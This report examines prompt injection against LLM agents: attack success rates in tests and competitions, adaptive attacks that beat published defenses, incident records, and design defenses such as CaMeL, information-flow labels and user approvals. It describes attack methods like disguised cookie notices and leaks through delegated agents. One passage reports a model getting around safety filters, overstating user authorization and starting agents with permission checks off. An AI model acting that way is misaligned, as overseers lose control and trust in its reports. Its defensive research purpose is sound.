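Under either explanation, the recovery system as a whole was a confused deputy. It had the authority to send a reset link for somebody's account, and people without that authority got it to send one. It is much less certain that anyone confused the language model. If Meta's letter is complete, the model passed on an ordinary request that other software should have refused, and a plain web form connected to the same code would have failed too. The reports of persuasion could also be true, since the model may have accepted a false claim of ownership before the missing check let the request through. Transcripts of the conversations would help settle this, but Meta's letter includes none.

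The case also falls outside Siu and colleagues' narrow definition. A recovery tool serves people who can't log in, so there is no authenticated user whose permissions could limit what it does. It has to verify who is asking before it can determine what that person is allowed to do. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity. It said it would repair the email check before bringing the tool back. The repair is in ordinary code, so if it covers every route to a password reset, it will work regardless of what a stranger tells the chatbot.

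## How often do these failures occur in tests and in use?

Most tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they want. The rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that single attempts at indirect prompt injection against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 0.4% of the time in one test and 91% of the time in another.

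### What a success rate depends on

An attack's success rate depends on how researchers define success. When Lan and colleagues gave their agent a list of permitted sites, the attack's success rate was 100% if attempted leaks were counted and 0% if only completed leaks were.

The failure rate also depends on whether testers count attempts or tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. But those two were on different tasks, so the attacker succeeded on 2 of the 14 tasks, or 14%.

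The gap between those figures comes from repetition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(n) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. A stranger who sent the office assistant one hostile email a day would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within ten weeks.

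Real attempts are not independent in this way. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so applying the formula to the average success rate overestimates how many tasks the attacker will beat. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. With 200 attempts per task, the formula predicts at least one success on nearly all of the 40 tasks, but the attacker beat only 27. The formula can also underestimate the number, because an attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts.

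Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of following it, the expected number of compromised agents is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the agents all run on the same model and tend to fail together, most such mailings will compromise no agents and a few will compromise many.

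How often attacks succeed also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. A test that uses a fixed list of known attacks measures how well a model resists those attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes attacks that fail.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models.

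The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a harmful result for competitors to cause. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up any of 100 patients but had instructions to open only the current user's record. Competitors didn't know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback and could try again. Software judged each attack first, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

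Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations, so about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's rate is violations divided by user sessions, which gives an average of 12.7%. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario, so the rate by scenario was 100%.

The per-session rates differ by type of violation and by whether the attack came from the user or from content the agent read:

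| Violation | Closest of the three failures | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | Data exfiltration | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action | Unauthorized tool execution | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Conflicting objectives | Policy bypass | 7.0% | none | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | Policy bypass or jailbreak | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| All | | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

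Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. The overall comparison isn't exact, because one type of violation had no indirect attacks, but indirect attacks succeeded more often in each of the other three. This agrees with McCauley and colleagues' finding that models handle conflicts worse when the lower-ranked text comes from a tool.

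The organizers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. An attacker who can't experiment on a victim's agent can therefore practice on a different model. Some attacks also worked in other scenarios with very small changes, and one of these caused violations in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

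The organizers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

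### Defenses inside or beside the model

Developers have tried to lower these rates by marking outside text, training models on examples of attacks, and adding detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The tests used automated attackers that adapted to each defense and a competition with more than 500 people.

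| Defense against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text with a separate program | Above 90% |
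| PIGuard | Detects hostile text with a separate program | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defenses were against jailbreaks, and the attacks beat them at least 98% of the time.

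Several of these defenses had done very well against fixed attacks. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for the two that change the prompt, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues found that the types of attack that worked without the prompt defenses also worked with them. In Lan and colleagues' test, marking the web page as untrusted made no difference either.

Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defense's original test, so their results don't show which defense is best. The results also don't predict failure rates in use. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those who faced detectors could see the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. But a widely sold product is easier to study, since an attacker can buy a copy and experiment on it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as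 one layer of defense because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

Training can also work better than it did for StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while training against attacks that improved during training gave meaningful protection. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against improving attacks, which cut human attackers' success by about two thirds.

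Anthropic's main detectors, which it calls prompt injection probes, inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. Gray Swan tested them on 40 coding tasks using an automated attacker called Shade, which made 200 attempts at each task. It also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using step-by-step reasoning, with the number of tasks Shade beat in parentheses.

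| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

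For Fable 5.1, the probes blocked more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't expect such rates in practice. Shade had trained on the same 40 tasks it then attacked, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. But a low rate may mean only that the attacker hasn't yet found the right approach. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one.

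A second model sometimes answers in Fable 5.1's place. When a filter flags a request as a cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two models because the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Users get answers from both models, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them.

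Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of it. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time, in a small sample. Both results can be right because the first covers only the attacks the firm tried.

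### Rates for current models

The best comparison across companies in Anthropic's report uses a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its competitions that worked on many models, covering 37 scenarios. The rates are the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
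| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. All the models faced attacks from the same set, but under different conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its probes. It tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked in the original competitions, because those models tend to do worse on attacks designed for them.

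On coding tasks, Fable 5.1's rate in this test was 0.3% within 15 attempts. The stronger Shade attacker, also on coding tasks, succeeded in 57% of single attempts. The scenarios differ, so the model's resistance to known attacks doesn't explain the whole gap, but a company that saw only the 0.3% figure would badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser with ten attack attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks taken from earlier work against Opus 4.7. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none of the 1,100 succeeded with auto mode on. Attempts within one environment resemble one another, so counting environments is safer than counting attempts. Zero successes in 110 environments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar environments. The result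 provides little evidence about attacks designed to get past auto mode.

OpenAI's published scores also show better resistance to direct injection than to indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. These scores come from a separate evaluation, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than a Claude model.

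PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models than Anthropic's report does. PromptArmor, a security company, planted attacks in long professional tasks, such as analyzing a portfolio of bonds, and counted outcomes such as stolen data or unauthorized changes to a system. Here are some of its results, with the margins of error it gives at 95% confidence:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
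| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

All the published percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 tasks run five times each, so these appear to be rates per run. The margins of error are too wide to rank neighboring models at the top, but the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is larger than those margins can explain. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark's high success rates on leading models, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. This incentive matters more for the absolute rates than for comparisons between the models.

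In this test, newer models often did much better than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, with a rate of 50.0% compared with 31.4%.

Opus 5 appears in both companies' results, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed and change the test:

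| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts or runs |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, first attempt | 0.4% |
| Browser tasks, attacks from work on an older model, no safeguards | 2.09% |
| Coding tasks, earlier Shade attacker, no probes | 2.68% |
| PromptArmor's professional tasks | 10.0% |
| Coding tasks, stronger Shade attacker, no probes | 90.93% |

Readers can reasonably compare attack success rates between models in one test, or between two attackers facing the same model on the same tasks. Figures from two different companies' reports can't establish which model is safer, even if both are labeled "attack success rate".

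### Failures in use

In a test, the researchers make sure that the agent meets an attack. Most emails and web pages contain none, so a test can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. For failures caused by an attacker, the number of incidents on public record depends on four quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{agent tasks} \times \text{share attacked} \times \text{share of attacks that succeed} \times \text{share of successes recorded}$$

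Tests estimate only the third.

For its August 2026 list for LLM applications, OWASP collected 7,714 publicly recorded incidents from vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. The incidents determined about a quarter of each entry's ranking, and a vote among practitioners determined the rest. ReversingLabs reports that this weighting allowed the incident data to move an entry by a tier when it clearly differed from the vote, but prevented imperfect data from rewriting the list.

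OWASP ranked prompt injection first among its top ten LLM risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. Its rank therefore reflects how dangerous practitioners consider it, rather than how often it appears in recorded incidents.

OWASP attributes the gap to defensive effort. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", it told Infosecurity Magazine. If so, the share of attacks that succeed is small. This is plausible for the best current models and for attackers who reuse known attacks. It is harder to believe for 2025, when attackers in the competition beat every model in every scenario and Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defenses they tried. The low incident count doesn't confirm the explanation, because it would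 be equally low if hardly anyone attacked.

Successful attacks may also go unrecorded. If an agent leaks data while giving a harmless answer, as in most of the leaks in Lan and colleagues' experiment, the user sees nothing to report. Vulnerability databases are suited to flaws in particular products, so they may miss attacks like the GitHub demonstration, which involved no bug in GitHub's server. Other incidents may be recorded under a different category. If a hostile email makes an agent leak a file, someone could reasonably classify the incident as sensitive information disclosure, a category where the vote and the incident data agreed closely. Reclassifying the 6,639 incidents by cause could test this.

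There may also be few attackers. The researchers who found the EchoLeak and ReLeak flaws in Microsoft's Copilot knew of no malicious use of either, and criminals may still find stolen passwords and ordinary phishing easier. But some people have attacked these systems, as in the Amazon Q and Instagram incidents. Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, which suggests that some organizations have traced breaches to prompt injection but doesn't show how many.

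Underreporting and a shortage of attackers probably explain more of the gap between test results and recorded attacks than good defenses do, because few attacks were on record even when researchers could beat nearly every defense they tested. If successful attacks go unrecorded, the damage is already larger than it looks. Damage could also grow quickly if attackers are few now and more take an interest, even if models become no more vulnerable.

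Failures without an attacker are easier to find in incident records. Misinformation, which covers false output that people or agents rely on, needs no attacker and is among the leading threats by number of incidents. Accidents also caused the largest counted leaks of data from agents: the published screenshots and the secrets in Claude Code's settings files.

While monitoring real work, Anthropic caught Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. It did all of this to carry out the user's task. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the model responses that Anthropic monitored, not counting any that the monitoring missed. The rate per task could be considerably higher, because an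 agent may need dozens of responses to finish one task.

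## Do the classical remedies work for LLM agents?

The classical remedies limit what a misled agent can do, whereas training and detectors make the model harder to mislead. The remedies can therefore work even if the model follows every instruction in an attacker's email. But agents often need outside text to do useful work, and a limit that stops an attacker may also stop the user's task.

### Least privilege

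Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, recommends replacing general connectors with read-only tools and having agents make requests under the user's own narrowly limited identity (reported in Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

The office assistant doesn't need its email-sending tool to summarize email. If the company disabled the tool for such requests, a stranger could not use it to steal a file by putting instructions in an email. But the assistant needs the tool when a user wants help sending replies, and the stranger's email may be the one that needs a reply.

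Under the rule that David C quotes from Willison and Bista, an LLM's privileges drop during a task to those of anyone whose text it is processing. The rule would affect the office assistant's tasks as follows:

| Task | Whose email the assistant reads | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize three unread emails | Two colleagues' and a stranger's | Possible if the software fetches all three at once |
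| Check whether the user is free at a proposed time | A stranger's | Lost, because the stranger can't see the calendar |
| Reply with a brochure the sender wants | A stranger's | Lost, because the stranger can't search the files |
| Find a contract the sender mentions | A colleague's | Possible if the colleague may open the contract |
| Add a proposed meeting to the calendar | A colleague's | Lost, unless the colleague can edit the calendar |

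Even the summary takes some care. A stranger has no right to open the user's mailbox, so the assistant can't fetch another email after reading the stranger's. The rule also no longer protects the colleagues' emails already in the context, so the software would have to show the summary only to the user, without loading any images.

The user can recover some of the lost tasks by opening a new session. For example, after reading the summary, the user could ask in a new session whether Thursday at three is free. The new context contains only the user's words, so the assistant has its full permissions back. Several designs automate this separation between reading outside text and acting.

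### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a milder principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

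| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model chooses, unless the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside text | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
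| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads outside text | The values the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action the model chose before the deletion |

The first five protect mainly against text from third parties. Context minimization is for cases where the user's own prompt may be hostile, such as when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

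Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze an email and calendar assistant much like the one in the office example. They expect it to lose little usefulness under a fixed plan, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. They also point out that a fixed plan doesn't protect the contents of those actions. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the plan properly includes a search and a reply, and the attacker's text can influence what the assistant searches for and writes.

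Other researchers are less optimistic about usefulness. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a planner restricted to trusted prompts struggles with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. Dealing with whatever is urgent in a user's inbox is one such task.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is the best-known attempt to make these ideas precise. It extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw in the earlier pattern that CaMeL addresses. Hostile text can't add a tool call, but it can make the second model return the wrong email address, and the planner will then send a document there.

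Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarize three unread emails. CaMeL gives this request, without the emails, to a privileged model. That model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
emails = read_unread_mail(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text or values. The stranger's email may cause this model to try to find a confidential file, but it cannot search for one. The program also contains no step that searches files or sends mail, so the stranger can at most corrupt the summary.

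CaMeL also needs an interpreter that tracks data. Suppose the user instead says, "Send our supplier the contract she asked for. Her address is in her last email." The program has to search the files and send a message to an address taken from an email. If an impostor wrote that email, the quarantined model will return the impostor's address.

The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so the address stays tagged as coming from an email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes these policies as Python functions. The company's policy for the mail tool might allow recipients the company already trusts and ask the user about any others.

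CaMeL stands for CApabilities for MachinE Learning, and the "capabilities" are these tags. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were references that granted access to a resource. CaMeL's tags are more like the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommended for cases where an attacker influences the content of a permitted action.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. Pairing the tasks with attacks gives 949 combinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate from the original evaluation. Other groups later measured lower rates.

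*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. Garby and colleagues ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with the SecureClaw defense, which lets the model choose each step after seeing earlier results.

| Test without attacks | Comparison | Tasks the comparison completed | Tasks CaMeL completed |
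|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | No defense | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 29.9% |

All three groups were promoting alternatives to CaMeL and had to adapt it to their own setups, so their results may understate how well it performs. Still, all three found that it completed far fewer tasks than the systems they compared it with.

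Few attacks succeeded against CaMeL in these tests. Xu and colleagues recorded 20 successes in 13,935 attempts, compared with 2,322 against the same models without a defense. *SecureClaw* recorded none in 629 attempts. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reported that 2.5% of newly written attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 17.5% without a defense. However, CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while another defense completed 90% and let through 7.5% of the attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, so the difference in security between the two defenses may be only one successful attack versus three.

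CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defense. In tests by Xu and colleagues, mostly on small models, the total rose from 28,000 to about 94,000 tokens per task, partly because the models had to keep repairing programs that wouldn't run.

The lost tasks have more than one cause. Some models can't write the program. Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a working one in 68% of runs. Stronger models can write it but have to do so before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early. The tests used teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks with the policy checks off, so the checks didn't cause these failures. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6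 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Policies account for further losses, which stronger models may not reduce. If a policy forbids a step that a task requires, a model can't complete the task however well it writes code. With policy checks on, the two models that Garby and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, each completed 18 of 48 runs.

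### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If the user pastes in hostile text from a web page, the privileged model processes it as part of the request. Tallam and Miller recommend screening requests for this reason. They also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the text it shows the user, so an instruction hidden in a document could appear in a summary and mislead the user.

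Some user requests give an outsider control of the agent. Garby and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the model wrote a program that could carry out many different instructions from the file, so whoever controlled the file could choose the agent's actions. Similarly, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill as a document directs and an attacker replaces the document, the agent pays the attacker while doing exactly what the user asked. Garby and colleagues report that such cases defeated several separately built systems or fell outside their scope, and consider them a limit of defenses based on where data came from.

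An attacker can also influence which part of an agent's plan runs. If the plan has the agent do one thing when an email is urgent and another when it isn't, the email's author can influence which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the plan already contained both options. It matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans have to allow for many things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that an attack disguised as a cookie notice could get past some of its extra checks.

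CaMeL's tags can miss information. In Garby and colleagues' example, a program changes a value only if an account balance is below some amount, and CaMeL updates the value's tag only when the program makes the change. If the balance is high, the value keeps its "public" tag, even though the lack of change reveals something about the balance. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a loop runs, or how long it takes, can reveal a secret without any tagged value leaving the system.

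CaMeL's protection also fails when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent messages, each using CaMeL. A coordinating agent put the database text into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. Text that an attacker had planted in the database could then make the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

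Multi-CaMeL, the repair proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with ordinary CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. The strongest models had little to gain on this test, because none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the defense might succeed more often.

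### Information-flow labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which can also work without a program written in advance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the version that Microsoft's researchers use. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is untrusted. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read the result:

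$$\mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

Two policies then cover most tools. The agent may take a consequential action only in a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send a message if every recipient is on the data's list of readers, or if it decided to send the message in a trusted context.

Unlike a list of permitted sites, these labels would have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration. The public wasn't among the permitted readers of the private details, and a stranger's bug report had influenced the decision to publish them.

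Labels can become too restrictive to be useful. An LLM mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on all of it. Every piece of data then ends up with every label, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. After reading one stranger's email, the office assistant could not take any consequential action for the rest of the session.

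*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that delays this by keeping untrusted text in variables that the planning model can't see. Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner can open a variable during the task, but doing so makes the whole context untrusted.

Another option is endorsement, in which someone declares a piece of untrusted data acceptable for a particular purpose. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, can write endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside data. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with policy checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks targeted a task that asks the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document. Removing endorsement blocked that attack, but the other two models then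 completed fewer tasks.

### The designers' reply

Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to judge these systems, as critics often do, by comparing the tasks they complete with those an unprotected agent completes. Real products don't let unprotected agents act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. In the usual comparison, the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected agent runs as if a user had approved every call.

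The Prudentia paper proposes measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals, and the total number of approvals it needs. An agent with labels has to ask only about actions that break a policy. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, so an email listing ten jobs requires one question instead of ten.

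The reply is persuasive about the comparison, but it leaves part of the security decision to the user. No real people read requests in the tests, which treated every step needed for a successful task as approved. Endorsement also makes each answer more consequential. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the email with ten jobs, a user who endorses the email without noticing approves that job too.

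Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, reply instead that the disadvantages of planning in advance tend to shrink as models improve. Their results support this, but the tests included no policies, so they can't show whether the disadvantages of enforcing policies will also shrink.

### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's designers concede that people have to write and update its policies. Willison, though enthusiastic about the system, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller warn that an organization with hundreds of tools could end up with hundreds of policy functions that duplicate or contradict one another.

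Developers might ask the model to write the policies instead. Xu and colleagues tested this on 15 models using Progent, a defense in which the agent's own model writes rules about permitted calls and software enforces them. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the models. The rules also blocked between 25% and 77% of the calls that agents under attack attempted in order to change something or send a message. Larger models did not write safer rules. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

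CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, derives its rules from the tools' documentation and the user's request. CapLite fixes the list of actions that will change something before the agent reads any outside text. Software then allows an action only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. If the user tells the office assistant to send a brochure to a particular address, the assistant can send it. If the user says only "the printing firm" and the address is in an old email, the assistant has to ask.

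CapLite partly solves the problem with Siu and colleagues' formula, which required knowing which decisions a user had left to outsiders. It assumes that the user never delegates recipients, amounts or destinations, but lets outside text influence dates and the wording of messages. No attack in its 13,935 trials made an agent take an action the attacker wanted. However, CapLite more than halved the share of tasks that these small models completed when not under attack, from 59.4% to 28.1%. In 43% of the failures, the plan left out an action that the task needed.

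### Checks in tools and on the network

A tool can check permissions itself, as in Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant. This stops users from exceeding their permissions, but it doesn't stop a stranger from exploiting those permissions through an email. A tool can also guard against the stranger by enforcing rules that apply no matter who gave the instruction, such as a list of permitted recipients or a limit on payments.

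Limits on outgoing connections, such as the list of permitted sites in Lan and colleagues' experiment, also apply regardless of what the model outputs, but they don't stop leaks through permitted services. Sandboxing isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer and the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but notes that someone has to configure each new capability.

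### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs leave a decision to the user when it can't be automated. This works only if the user reads the request carefully and understands it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

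Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. Human testers caught six of those 116, so in this test, asking a person to approve the commands that passed the classifier would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

Anthropic was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and developers may be more careful with their own files. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect of the command clear.

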